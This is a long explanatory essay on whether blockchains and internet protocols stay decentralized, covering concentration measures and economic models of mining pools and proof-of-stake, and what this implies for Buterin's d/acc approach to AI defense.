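# Does decentralized technology stay decentralized? The record of blockchains and internet protocols, and what it implies for AI defense

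## What d/acc claims, how these systems work, and how concentration is measured

Decentralized technology lets many independent parties run a system together without depending on any particular one. Email is the oldest example still in daily use. A university, a company or a hobbyist can run a mail server, and the servers exchange messages under published rules. Mastodon and similar social networks use the same arrangement for public posts. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, applied decentralization to money. Thousands of computers keep copies of one ledger of payments, called a blockchain, and no bank has the authority to correct it. Ethereum, which followed in 2015, added programs that run on the shared ledger.

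Most people who build such systems want to stop any company or government from deciding who may take part. A system's design by itself determines only who can run it. Control is dispersed if, in practice, no small group can block, censor or change the system. A system may start with dispersed control and lose it as users gather around a few large operators, which is usually called recentralization.

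Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a proposal to address the dangers of advanced AI by speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. If control of these technologies tends to end up in few hands, the proposal loses much of its point.

### Buterin's programme

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created Ethereum, set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), during a dispute between people who wanted AI to advance faster and people who feared it. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin agreed with the "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), who want technology in general to advance as quickly as possible, that delay does great harm. He disagreed with them about AI, which he regards as a new type of mind rather than another tool, and about weapons, because their enthusiasm seemed to him to depend on the belief that the strongest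 power will reliably be on the right side.

Buterin was just as wary of the usual remedies, which included "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope they use it wisely. He took OpenAI as a warning, because its board of five had just tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, on the basis of secret information. He also ran nine versions of a small social media poll asking whether people would rather let one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

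Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), summarizes the alternative as building technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense toward defense, without giving central authorities more power. He argues that these two goals support each other. Where attack is easy, people live in danger until someone strong enough offers protection, and that protector tends to stay in power. Communities can govern themselves more easily when defense is easy. His usual example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbors. Decentralization also helps defense, because a safety measure that relies on a central authority is exposed to that authority's errors. Buterin cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

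d/acc covers physical, biological, cyber and information defense. Buterin's examples of physical defense include sturdy infrastructure that does not depend on long supply chains, and his examples of biological defense include air filtering, cheap tests and open-source vaccines. Cyber defense includes hardened operating systems, blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else. He uses "info defense" for cases where reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. His favorite tool for these cases is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a Twitter post when users from opposing political camps rate the correction helpful.

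*d/acc: one year later* also explains the programme by describing what goes wrong when one of its three elements is missing. Without the preference for defense, decentralized acceleration leaves the world open to catastrophe or to a self-appointed protector. Without decentralization, defensive technology makes the center a source of risk. Without acceleration, decentralized defense fails because whoever cheats and advances anyway gets ahead. The programme therefore calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Buterin has kept this position, and in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he rejects plans in which well-meaning AI companies race to build powerful systems before worse companies do.

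### Where the programme takes lasting dispersal for granted

Much of this depends on decentralized tools staying decentralized, and in several places Buterin writes as if they will. *My techno-optimism* says that blockchains give people a "shared hard drive" that does not depend on central actors, and that cryptocurrency lets them save and pay without third parties who could change the rules on a whim. Both statements assume that a system designed to be decentralized will be decentralized in practice. *d/acc: one year later* calls d/acc an extension of crypto's underlying values to other areas of technology. It opens with a scene from 2042 in which a pandemic fades because people own pocket air testers, hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions, and many thousands of participants supply data. The testers work because they receive a software update within a day of the virus's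 sequencing. Buterin does not say who writes the updates or whether there is more than one such supplier by 2042.

Elsewhere Buterin is much more careful. He describes email as "very oligopolistic in practice", because the fight against spam has made it hard to run one's own server or start a new provider. He also draws a warning from his own blockchain, Ethereum. Its maintainers try to keep any single version of its software from running on more than half of the network, because an error in that version would then mislead most of the network at once. The share of Prysm, once the dominant version, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin counts this as a partial success, and says it happened because people noticed the problem, agreed that it was one, and pressed each other to switch, not through an automatic market process.

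Buterin's sharpest doubt is about AI itself. Some opponents of a single world AI project want many companies to develop many AIs, so that each checks the others. His experience with Ethereum makes him worry that this balance is "an inherently unstable equilibrium", and he notes that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. He explained his reasoning in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. If every AI improves at the same exponential rate, one with a 10 percent lead keeps a 10 percent lead. But if growth is faster than exponential, so that more capable AIs also improve at a higher rate, the leader's percentage lead grows by itself. A single large discovery could also increase it suddenly.

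Decentralized technology can also be hard to fund. Buterin concedes in *d/acc: one year later* that minimizing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He says some companies support themselves with open-source work, but other important projects need continuing outside support, so he puts much effort into new ways of funding goods that benefit everyone but are hard to charge for. He also reports that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and hardware, are proprietary. Those fields often don't yet have a decentralized design whose durability anyone could examine.

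Buterin also keeps one centralized measure in reserve. If legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new signatures every week from three major international bodies. The signatures would apply to all devices or none, so nobody could quietly exempt a favored army or company. Buterin tries to keep this central power as narrow as possible, but its inclusion shows that he does not expect decentralized tools to be enough in every case.

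Buterin claims less in the two essays than the slogan suggests. He holds that decentralization is worth building for and that deliberate effort can preserve it, at least well enough to be useful, but not that it maintains itself. Engineers, investors and users have been trying to preserve it for decades, so his claim can be partly checked against the record.

### Three claims that evidence can test

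The assumption behind d/acc breaks up into three separate claims, and a system can bear out one of them while failing another.

The simplest claim, and the easiest to get wrong, is that decentralized design produces dispersed control. Anyone can tell from the rules whether a design is open, but seeing who controls the system requires knowing who does the work and who could refuse to do it. In *Decentralisation*, a review of the ideas behind such systems across several disciplines, Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman (2021) write that technical decentralization always raises hopes of social, political and economic decentralization but does not always produce it. Anyone may mine bitcoin, for example, but a miner with cheap electricity has an advantage that no rule of the protocol removes. An open system in which a handful of parties could block a transaction would count against the claim.

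One claim is that the dispersal lasts as the system grows. A young network may have even shares only because nobody has yet had reason to specialize. Growth brings rewards, which attract investment. Bodó and colleagues point out that the file-sharing system BitTorrent and the anonymity network Tor both favor participants with more bandwidth, so an early advantage can grow. They see a similar drift in decision-making, where past a certain size, influence concentrates among people with the reputation, time and money to take part, even if everyone has a vote. Testing the claim therefore requires measurements over years, preferably across a period in which the system became much larger or much more valuable.

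Where a system is not dispersed, users can still leave or correct it. Blockchain users mainly leave as a group by forking, which means continuing with changed rules or a copied ledger, while an email user can move to another provider. Users can also correct a system from within, as in the decline of Prysm. Bodó and colleagues say forks rarely succeed, because a new network is hard to set up and either network may fail, the old one from bad rules and the new one from lack of support. This matters because the harm from concentration depends on how easily users can leave. An operator that abuses a 60 percent share will soon lose part of it if leaving is easy, so the concentration may do little harm, but the same share gives it power over users who cannot easily leave.

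### How a blockchain chooses who writes the next block

A blockchain is a ledger divided into blocks, each of which refers to the one before it. Many computers hold copies, so they need a way to agree on who adds the next block. Blockchains tie the right to add a block to something expensive, because if each computer simply had one vote, a single person could pose as a million computers at almost no cost.

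In proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses, the costly resource is computation. A participant, called a miner, gathers waiting transactions into a candidate block, adds an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a function whose output looks random. If the output falls below a set target, the block is valid. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner with a tenth of the total computing power wins about a tenth of the blocks. Everyone else can check a winning block with one calculation. The winner collects newly issued coins and fees. Participants follow the valid chain that took the most work to build, so anyone with more than half of the computing power can outpace all the others combined. They can then keep chosen transactions out of the ledger or undo their own payments, but they cannot spend other people's coins. A small miner working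 alone might wait years for a win, so most join a mining pool, which combines miners' computing power and shares out the rewards.

Ethereum worked this way until September 2022, then changed to proof of stake, where the required resource is money. Participants called validators deposit coins. Every few seconds the software randomly picks a validator to propose a block, with odds proportional to its deposit, and other validators vote on the proposal. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of the deposit. A block becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the deposited coins have endorsed it, so a group with more than one third can delay this by not voting. The threshold has roots in an older result, which Bodó and colleagues recount, that under certain conditions the members of a computer network can agree on a common output as long as no more than about a third of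 them are faulty or malicious. Owners who lack the minimum deposit, or who don't want to keep a machine running, can hand their coins to a service. In liquid staking, the service gives them a tradable token in return, so they earn rewards and can still sell their holding.

### Token votes and federation

Power over a blockchain system includes writing its blocks and also deciding on its rules and its money. Many projects give those decisions to the holders of a token, a ledger entry that people can buy and sell. Holders vote by signing a message for or against a proposal, and the software counts tokens rather than people for the same reason that it does not count computers. An organization that makes most of its decisions this way is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. In many DAOs, a successful vote automatically triggers the payment or code change. Ethereum has no binding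 vote on its own rules, and a fairly small group of developers settles most changes on regular calls. In the disputes of 2016 and 2017, they also looked at Carbonvote, an informal poll weighted by holdings of ether, Ethereum's currency. Buterin admits in *My techno-optimism* that a few wealthy holders dominated its results. He would prefer a poll that also counts other signs of membership, such as proof of having attended events or contributed to projects.

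Federation is older than blockchains and needs no shared ledger. Each user has an account on a server, and the servers pass messages to one another under a common protocol. To send an email from one provider to another, the sender's server looks up which machine receives mail for the recipient's domain and delivers the message there. Mastodon works the same way. Engineers often use a classification of networks that the researcher Paul Baran drew up in 1964. As Bodó and colleagues explain it, a centralized network has one hub, a decentralized network (in the narrow sense) has local hubs that each serve their own users and connect to other hubs, and a distributed network has participants with about as many connections as one another. Federated networks are of the decentralized type, so the operator of a server can read, block or delete what passes through it, and can refuse all messages from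 another server. Users are protected to the extent that they have other servers to move to and those servers still accept each other's messages.

### Measuring concentration

Researchers measure how power is divided in these systems with a few standard numbers. Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of them in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" on measuring decentralization in blockchains. Suppose n parties hold shares s₁, s₂, …, sₙ of some resource, such as blocks written or tokens owned, and the shares add up to 1.

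The Nakamoto coefficient, which bears the name of Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of parties that together hold a majority. With the shares in order from largest to smallest, it is

the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > 1/2.

The threshold can be set to a value other than 1/2. For Ethereum's proof of stake, one third is often more informative, because one third of the stake is enough to stall the system. The coefficient is the number of parties that would have to conspire to reach the threshold, so a low number means that control is concentrated.

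The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, measures inequality among all holders. With holdings x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in order from smallest to largest, it is

G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)) − (n + 1)/n.

It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder among very many has everything.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squared shares:

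HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal firms score 0.1. Regulators usually express shares in percent, which puts a monopoly at 10,000. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, a market above 2,500 was highly concentrated. The 2023 guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800.

If five operators hold 35, 25, 15, 15 and 10 percent of a network, the Nakamoto coefficient at a threshold of one half is 2, because the largest holds less than half and the two largest together hold 60 percent. At a threshold of one third it is 1, because the largest operator alone holds more than a third. The HHI is 0.1225 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.24, or 2,400 on the scale regulators use. The Gini coefficient is also 0.24, by coincidence.

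Suppose a thousand tiny holders join, together owning 1 percent, and the original five divide the other 99 percent in the old proportions. Control barely changes. The same two operators still have a majority, and the HHI falls only from 0.240 to 0.235, but the Gini jumps to 0.99. The Gini can also mislead in the opposite direction. If one company turns out to own both of the original operators with 15 percent, control is more concentrated and the HHI rises to 0.285, but the Gini falls to 0.20 because the four remaining owners are closer in size than the five were.

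| Case | Nakamoto coefficient (majority) | Nakamoto coefficient (one third) | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operators: 35, 25, 15, 15 and 10 percent | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| The same five, plus 1,000 holders with 1 percent in total | 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.235 |
| The same five, with one owner behind both 15 percent shares | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.285 |

A very high Gini for a token with millions of owners is therefore weak evidence about control, since it may mostly reflect the many people who hold a few cents' worth. A low Gini doesn't show that control is widely spread either, since two operators with half the network each have a Gini of 0. The Nakamoto coefficient can miss differences in how operators' shares are distributed. It is 2 in all three rows of the table, and it would also be 2 if the leading operator had 50 percent and its nearest rival 5.

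The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of formula. Ovezik and colleagues computed the Gini of bitcoin ownership over time, once for all addresses and once for only the thousand richest. The two series had a rank correlation of −0.93, which means that when inequality rose by one measure, it usually fell by the other. The choice of cut-off can therefore change whether inequality appears to rise or fall. In mining, nobody can observe computing power directly, so researchers usually estimate it by counting blocks. A miner who wrote x of the last n blocks presumably had about x/n of the power. Luck distorts the count too much over a single day for reliable estimates, so Ovezik and colleagues use a seven-day window. The count still omits miners who tried that week but won nothing, which lowers the Gini.

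Having more participants does not necessarily make a system less concentrated, either. Ovezik and colleagues compared the various measures on five blockchains and found that the number of participants varied separately from the evenness of their shares in proof-of-work systems, but that the two moved together in proof-of-stake systems.

Measured concentration also depends on who counts as one party. An owner can split holdings across many addresses, and most of the studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed did not try to group addresses by owner, so they probably overstate decentralization. Researchers usually treat a mining pool as one party because it acts as one organization. This can overstate concentration, since the pool's computing power belongs to many separate miners who can switch to another pool. A pool with 35 percent of the blocks is a serious concentration if its miners would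 stay while the operator censored payments, and a much smaller one if they would leave within hours, but block counts don't show which they would do.

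## Economic models of why open networks concentrate

Miners who join a pool and coin owners who hand their coins to a staking service voluntarily give up some independence. Economists and computer scientists have explained such choices with models in which every participant seeks the best return. Four causes of concentration recur in this work: risk sharing, economies of scale, the difficulty of identifying participants, and network effects. Risk sharing is the most familiar of these causes and probably the weakest.

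### Pools and the sharing of risk

Bitcoin adds about one block every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total computing power wins about 0.53 blocks a year on average. Each attempt is independent and very unlikely to succeed, so the number of wins follows a Poisson distribution. The miner has to pay for electricity every month, but the chance of winning nothing is e^(−0.53), or about 59 percent, over one year and 35 percent over two.

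Joining a pool removes most of the luck from a miner's income without changing the expected amount, apart from the fee. The table gives the standard deviation of a miner's income over thirty days as a percentage of the average.

| Where the miner works | Blocks expected in 30 days | Variation in income |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with 0.001 percent of the power | 0.04 | 481 percent |
| In a pool with 1 percent | 43 | 15 percent |
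| In a pool with 5 percent | 216 | 7 percent |
| In a pool with 20 percent | 864 | 3 percent |

Miners get nearly all of the benefit of smoother income by joining a pool, and choosing a very large one adds little. A miner can also get the effect of a large pool by dividing machines among small ones. Five pools with 1 percent each smooth income exactly as well as one pool with 5 percent.

In *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, Cong, He and colleagues (2021) conclude that pools need not undermine decentralization. In their model, miners spread their computing power across pools, and each pool's manager sets a fee. Larger pools charge more, attract fewer miners relative to their size, and grow more slowly. They charge more because of how Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty. Blocks keep arriving every ten minutes however many machines are running, so a new machine adds no blocks to the total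 and reduces what existing machines earn. When a low fee draws in new machines, a manager with 30 percent of the network bears almost a third of that loss, while one with 1 percent bears very little, so the larger pool's manager has more reason to keep the fee high. Cong and colleagues argue that the main harm from pools is a large increase in the network's electricity use, because pools make mining less risky and so intensify the race to add machines.

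The argument depends on miners moving freely between pools and on managers profiting from size mainly through fees. A manager who could also earn money from control, for example by selling favorable positions in a block, might cut the fee to win a larger share. If a few pools already dominate, their slower growth should shrink their lead, but the model doesn't predict when that lead would disappear.

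### Fixed costs and cheaper machines

Miners can undo concentration among mining pools by switching pools. Concentration among the owners of mining machines is harder to reverse, and economies of scale directly encourage it.

Suppose a network pays miners a total reward B each day, in proportion to their computing power, and that all the miners together spend E on electricity at the same price. A miner with a share s of the power receives sB and pays sE. Each operator also pays a fixed cost F, for a computer that stores the ledger, an internet connection and the time to look after both, however few machines the operator has. The daily profit is

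s(B − E) − F,

which is positive only if

s > F / (B − E).

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a profit formula of this form for proof-of-work systems in general. Suppose the network's total reward is $1 million a day, its total electricity bill is $900,000, and each operator has a fixed cost of $10. An operator then needs 0.01 percent of the network to break even, so at most 10,000 operators can survive. But the remaining profit attracts more machines. Once they push the electricity bill to $990,000, the break-even share is 0.1 percent and at most 1,000 operators can survive. Competition has raised the minimum size, even though the fixed cost is still $10, by shrinking the margin that has to cover it.

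Large operators earn more per machine because they spread fixed costs over more machines. If all operators reinvest the same fraction of profit, the large ones grow faster. Small operators can save on fixed costs by merging, or by handing their machines to an operator that already pays those costs. Proof of stake avoids the electricity bill, but fixed costs still favor large operators. If coins earn 3 percent a year and a validator costs $1,000 a year to run, an owner with less than about $33,000 in coins loses money by running one. Validators on Solana, a proof-of-stake blockchain, face fixed costs of this kind, and email providers face a similar cost in spam filtering.

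In *Bitcoin* (2018), Arnosti and Weinberg showed that mining can concentrate heavily even without a fixed cost. In their model, miners compete for a prize of fixed value. Each miner i buys computing power qᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of the total power, Q. If all miners have the same costs, they end up with equal shares, however many there are. A miner gains less from each machine it adds, because the new machine takes some of its winnings from the miner's old ones.

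That restraint turns out to be weak when costs differ. A miner who already has a share xᵢ of the power gains (1 − xᵢ)/Q from one more unit, since the fraction xᵢ of what the unit wins would have gone to the same miner anyway. The miner keeps buying until this gain equals the cost cᵢ, which gives

xᵢ = 1 − cᵢQ.

A miner j with higher costs takes part only if cⱼQ is below 1, so xᵢ is at least 1 − cᵢ/cⱼ. For example, a miner whose costs are 20 percent lower than those of another active miner has at least 20 percent of the network's computing power, however many other miners there are.

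Arnosti and Weinberg turn this into a test of which miners take part. A miner takes part only if the percentages by which cheaper rivals undercut its costs add up to less than 100. If three rivals have costs 20 percent lower and five have costs 10 percent lower, the sum is 110 and the miner stays out. In one of their examples, the miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, so every miner's costs are less than twice the cheapest miner's. Only seven take part, with about 43, 24, 15, 9, 5, 3 and 1 percent of the mining power. The Nakamoto coefficient is 2 and the HHI is 0.28, far above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

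In a second version of the model, rewards grow slightly faster than investment, even if all miners have the same costs. A miner who invests q gets rewards in proportion to q^α, with α above 1. Every active miner must then have a share of at least 1 − 1/α, so at most α/(α − 1) miners can take part. If α is 1.1, doubling an investment multiplies its weight in the draw by 2.14 instead of 2, and at most 11 miners can take part. Arnosti and Weinberg give several reasons why α might exceed 1. Large operations get discounts on hardware and cool it more cheaply. When two miners finish a block at almost the same time, the network keeps only one, and a large miner is more likely to find the next block and build on its own. Large miners may also profit by briefly withholding a block while others waste effort building on the previous one.

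A more efficient miner may also have no reason to enter, even if the incumbents do nothing to exclude it. With α at 1.1 and eleven equal miners already in place, a formula in the paper implies that a newcomer whose costs are 8 percent lower would gain nothing by entering.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The model lets each miner buy unlimited power at a constant unit cost. In practice, a cheap hydroelectric plant has limited output, and a miner who must pay more for each additional megawatt will stop growing sooner. The model also assumes a single round of investment and a prize whose value doesn't depend on how concentrated mining becomes. Its finding that cost advantages concentrate mining seems more reliable than its numbers. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (2019), which follows miners' wealth over time, likewise finds that cheaper energy or better equipment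 helps one miner become dominant.

### Why a network cannot easily reward smallness

A network might try to cancel these advantages by paying small participants more per machine or per coin. Kwon and colleagues studied whether any payment rule could do this in a system that anyone may join without proving who they are. They call a system decentralized if at least m participants run their own computers, called nodes, and the most powerful participant has at most 1 + ε times the power of the one at a chosen percentile, δ. Full decentralization means that m is large and both ε and δ are zero, so everyone has the same power. A participant's power includes any power others have delegated to them, so a mining pool counts as one participant, its manager.

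Four conditions are together enough to bring a system to this state from any starting point:

- At least m nodes earn a profit.
- Participants do not gain by combining their power in fewer than m hands.
- A participant at or above the chosen percentile does not gain by running several nodes instead of one.
- The power of the richest node and that of the node at the chosen percentile converge over time.

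A rule that satisfies most of them is easy to find. Suppose a node's rewards are proportional to the square root of the number of coins it holds. A node with 100 coins has a weight of 10 and a node with 1 coin has a weight of 1, so the small node earns ten times as much per coin and gradually catches up. But the owner of the 100 coins can raise their total weight from 10 to 100 by splitting the coins among 100 nodes.

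Engineers call such false identities Sybils. Kwon and colleagues say that deterring them requires a positive "Sybil cost", meaning that one person running several nodes must pay more than several people running one node each. An entry fee or a registration puzzle does not achieve this, because one person with a hundred nodes would pay the same fees or solve the same number of puzzles as a hundred people with one node each. Charging the single owner more requires a way to identify which nodes belong to the same person. A government or a company could check, but the system would then depend on that checker.

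Designers could instead reduce the total payout as the number of nodes rises, so that participants lose by splitting. But participants would then gain by merging into a few nodes and sharing the larger payout. Kwon and colleagues prove that without a Sybil cost, the only rules that let every node profit and give no one a reason to split or merge are those that make each node's expected profit strictly proportional to its resources. Rich and poor participants then grow at the same expected rate, so the gap between them can close only by chance.

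Their main theorem limits how likely that luck is. If the participant at the chosen percentile starts with one ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, the chance that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000, even with unlimited time. That figure assumes that one reward can add as much as a tenth of the richest participant's starting power. They estimate that in Bitcoin it could add less than a thousandth, which makes the chance even smaller. In Slush, a Bitcoin mining pool, they found that the median miner had less than one fifteen-thousandth of the largest miner's power.

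The theorem applies to participants who merge or split whenever it is profitable and who all reinvest profit at the same rate. It proves only that equality is extremely unlikely when people start with very unequal wealth, although the paper's title implies that it is impossible. It also leaves open whether a Sybil cost is possible without a trusted authority, which Kwon and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They found partial Sybil costs in a few blockchains where coin holders elect a fixed number of block producers, including EOS and TRON, but a producer can avoid the cost by pretending that its nodes belong to different people.

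A more important gap for d/acc is that the theorem concerns equality, and dispersed control requires much less than that. Imagine 100 operators with 0.9 percent of a network each, and 1,000 more with 0.01 percent each. The largest operators are 90 times as powerful as the smallest, so the system is far from fully decentralized, yet at least 56 operators would have to act together to form a majority. The theorem allows such a network, but it rules out relying on a payment rule to produce one if the designers have no way to recognize people and the starting wealth is very uneven.

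*Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues, 2025) considers networks designed to favor capable participants, such as those with fast hardware, without concentrating coins in a few hands. In its model, dividing each reward equally among all participants never reduces measured decentralization. But the same obstacle arises, because a large holder can pose as several small ones and collect several shares. The network then looks more decentralized, including by the Nakamoto coefficient, though control hasn't changed.

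### Network effects and staking tokens

A product has a network effect when each user gets more from it because others use it too. A chat program is useless to someone whose friends are all on another one. The effect can also be indirect, as when programmers write for the system with the most users and their programs attract more users. Unlike economies of scale, which lower an operator's costs, a network effect raises what users will pay or put up with. A large service can therefore keep its lead even if a small rival is cheaper and better run.

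Liquid staking has this kind of effect. People who stake this way care how easily they can sell the token they receive. Buyers, exchanges and lending programs prefer the token that already trades most, which makes it easier to sell and attracts more stakers. In *Canonical LST*, Bourgoin, Breitman and colleagues (2026) describe a "winner-take-all" dynamic in which a private company could gain disproportionate power over a blockchain. They designed a competing token for the Tezos blockchain, and assert the dynamic without modeling it.

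A minimal model shows what it requires. Suppose two staking tokens, A and B, pay the same rewards, and that the convenience of a token is worth L times its share of users. If A has a share a, a new user prefers A when

L(2a − 1) > fee of A − fee of B.

When users are evenly divided, even a tiny lead or discount decides where the next user goes, and each user who follows adds to the lead. If L is worth one percentage point of return a year and A has 80 percent of the users, A can charge up to 0.6 points more than B and still attract the next user. If A's fee is below 0.6 points, B can win that user only by paying them to join.

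The conclusion weakens if L doesn't keep growing with size. Someone who wants to sell $5,000 worth of a token may see no difference between a market that can absorb $10 million and one that can absorb $1 billion. If most users are like that, several tokens can coexist once each has passed a modest size. The conclusion also weakens if traders readily exchange one staking token for another. Stakers don't gain liquidity by splitting their coins among five thinly traded tokens, though, because each token is still hard to sell. Miners, by contrast, can get income as steady as a large pool's by joining five small pools.

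Common protocols are the usual remedy for network effects. Mail servers all exchange messages, so the benefit of a large network belongs to email as a whole rather than to the largest provider. This works only for the functions the protocol covers. An operator can still build its own network effect on anything else, such as a directory of users or a market for its token.

### Whether proof of stake makes the rich richer

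Dividing proof-of-stake rewards in proportion to stake leaves each validator's share of the total unchanged. In an example from Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Rich Get Richer*, four validators with 45, 25, 20 and 10 percent of the stake divide a reward of 100 coins in those proportions, so each ends up with more coins but the same percentage. *Rich Get Richer* still states outright that proof of stake must concentrate wealth. Critics often make this claim because those with the most coins win the most rewards and can stake those too. *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, by Fanti, Kogan and colleagues, treats this as a primary concern about such systems.

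Real systems pick winners at random, which makes the question harder. Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, answer it with a classic problem in probability, Pólya's urn. Someone draws a colored ball from an urn, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats. The colors are investors and the balls are coins. In the authors' example, ten investors have one coin each. One of them wins a new coin, and that investor's share rises from 1/10 to 2/11 while everyone else's falls to 1/11. For any one investor the expected share is

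(1/10 × 2/11) + (9/10 × 1/11) = 1/10,

exactly what it was before. The same holds for unequal holdings. A rich investor is more likely to win, but also loses more share in the rounds that someone else wins, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

An investor's share can change even though its expected value does not. Early luck lasts, because an investor who wins the first few rounds has better odds in all later ones. If the reward is always one coin and an investor starts with a share π of a currency that has N coins, the variance of the investor's final share is π(1 − π)/(N + 1). If two investors start with one coin each, any final division between them is equally likely, but if they start with a thousand each, the standard deviation of the final share is about one percentage point.

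Average concentration therefore rises a little, even though no investor's expected share does. With N coins and an HHI of H at the start, the expected HHI in the long run is H + (1 − H)/(N + 1). For the ten investors with one coin each, the HHI rises on average from 0.10 to 0.18. If they start with 1,000 coins each, it rises only to 0.1001. A large blockchain has many times more coins than it pays out in a single reward, so luck hardly matters unless rewards grow as fast as the supply. Roşu and Saleh show that when rewards do grow that fast, shares can still end up far from where they started, however many coins there are.

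Roşu and Saleh also find that investors who care only about expected returns have no reason to hoard coins. Buying more coins wins them more rewards, but new issues dilute those coins, and the gain and the loss are equal. The popular claim is therefore wrong about proportional rewards alone. However, proportional rewards don't correct an unequal starting distribution either. Ferraioli and colleagues extend the result to rules that give a fixed weight to both capability and coins, and find that these rules never correct an early imbalance, so in this model a few founders who control a network at the start will still control it later.

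Real networks break the model's assumptions. In the model, every coin is entered in the draw, but many people never stake theirs. If stakers have 30 of 100 coins and receive one new coin, their share of all coins rises to 30.7 percent and everyone else's falls. Wealth therefore shifts toward the rich if they stake a larger fraction of their coins than others do. The model also leaves out costs. In practice, a small owner who can't meet the minimum deposit or the fixed cost must pay a service to stake for them. If the service keeps a tenth of a 3 percent annual return, an owner who stakes alone slowly pulls ahead, and after twenty years has 6 percent more coins than a customer who started with the same number.

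Profits from ordering transactions may matter more. On Ethereum, whoever arranges a block can sometimes earn money by placing one trade just before another. If large operators earn more per staked coin because they can afford better software for this, an operator with twice the stake gets more than twice the rewards. This matches the second version of Arnosti and Weinberg's model, in which operators' shares of the stake no longer stay constant on average.

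Roşu and Saleh's model differs most from real networks in tracking who owns coins rather than who runs validators. A staking service may own few coins but operate a third of the network with its customers' coins. Its share can double in a year because more customers choose it, without any compounding of rewards. The urn model also doesn't allow people to join or leave, as they do in real networks. When new investors keep arriving, as in *Stability of shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol* (2022), the initial investors' shares fall over time.

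The limited data available suggest that entry and exit affect concentration more than compounding does. Ferraioli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Irresberger and Yang, who found that entry and exit drive concentration in working proof-of-stake systems, and that large stakes do not compound disproportionately. Tylinski, Satybaldy and Tasca (2025), in *Consensus Power Inequality*, found that the Gini coefficient for Ethereum rose from about 0.70 to 0.85 when it changed to proof of stake. Rewards of a few percent a year could not have raised it that much at once. The change replaced the participants, from 44 mining pools and miners in the data to 100 staking pools and stakers. Some of the increase may come from counting more small participants.

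### How far the models can predict

The models are much more reliable about whether a network will tend to concentrate than about how far. They identify the conditions under which larger participants have an advantage, and they can show that a popular explanation fails, as with compounding. But Arnosti and Weinberg's limit on the number of miners is 11 if α is 1.1, 21 if it is 1.05 and 101 if it is 1.01, and it would be hard to estimate α from real mining costs precisely enough to choose among these limits. Their model also describes where investment settles, but not how long miners take to get there as they wait for hardware and sign power contracts.

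The models also provide little insight into what a dominant operator would do. One argument for restraint is that users may sell a network's currency if they see a few operators gain control, which would hurt large holders most. Arnosti and Weinberg mention this possibility but set it aside because they think speculation drives most changes in bitcoin's price. Ferraioli and colleagues include it by making the token's value depend on how decentralized the active participants are. Even so, rules that give nearly every reward to the most capable participant can drive the network to the lowest possible level of decentralization when participants look only one round ahead. Those participants decide only whether to take part, and none of these models includes an operator who must decide whether to obey a government order to block a payment.

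## Measurements of mining, staking and block building

Three mining pools often account for more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. On Ethereum, three staking businesses hold more than a third of the deposited coins, which is enough to stall the network, and on Solana about 20 validators could do the same. These counts indicate roughly how far concentration has gone, which the economic models could not. They are a weaker guide to control, because the people who lend these operators their machines or coins can take them back, though this is easier in some cases than in others.

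### Bitcoin's pools and their miners

Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool together frequently account for more than 50 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, according to Basis Desk's AI-written explainer *Mining Pool Centralization* (November 2026). When they do, Bitcoin's Nakamoto coefficient is at most three. A pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into a block, and its miners supply only the computation. Three operators can therefore choose the contents of most blocks, although many separate owners run the machines.

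If the three had 55 percent of the power and all left out a certain payment, other pools would still include it, after an average wait of about 22 minutes instead of 10. To keep it out for good, the three would also have to ignore every block that contained it and build a longer chain without it. Everyone could see this, and their miners could respond by switching pools, as many did in 2014 when the pool GHash.io reached about half of the network's power.

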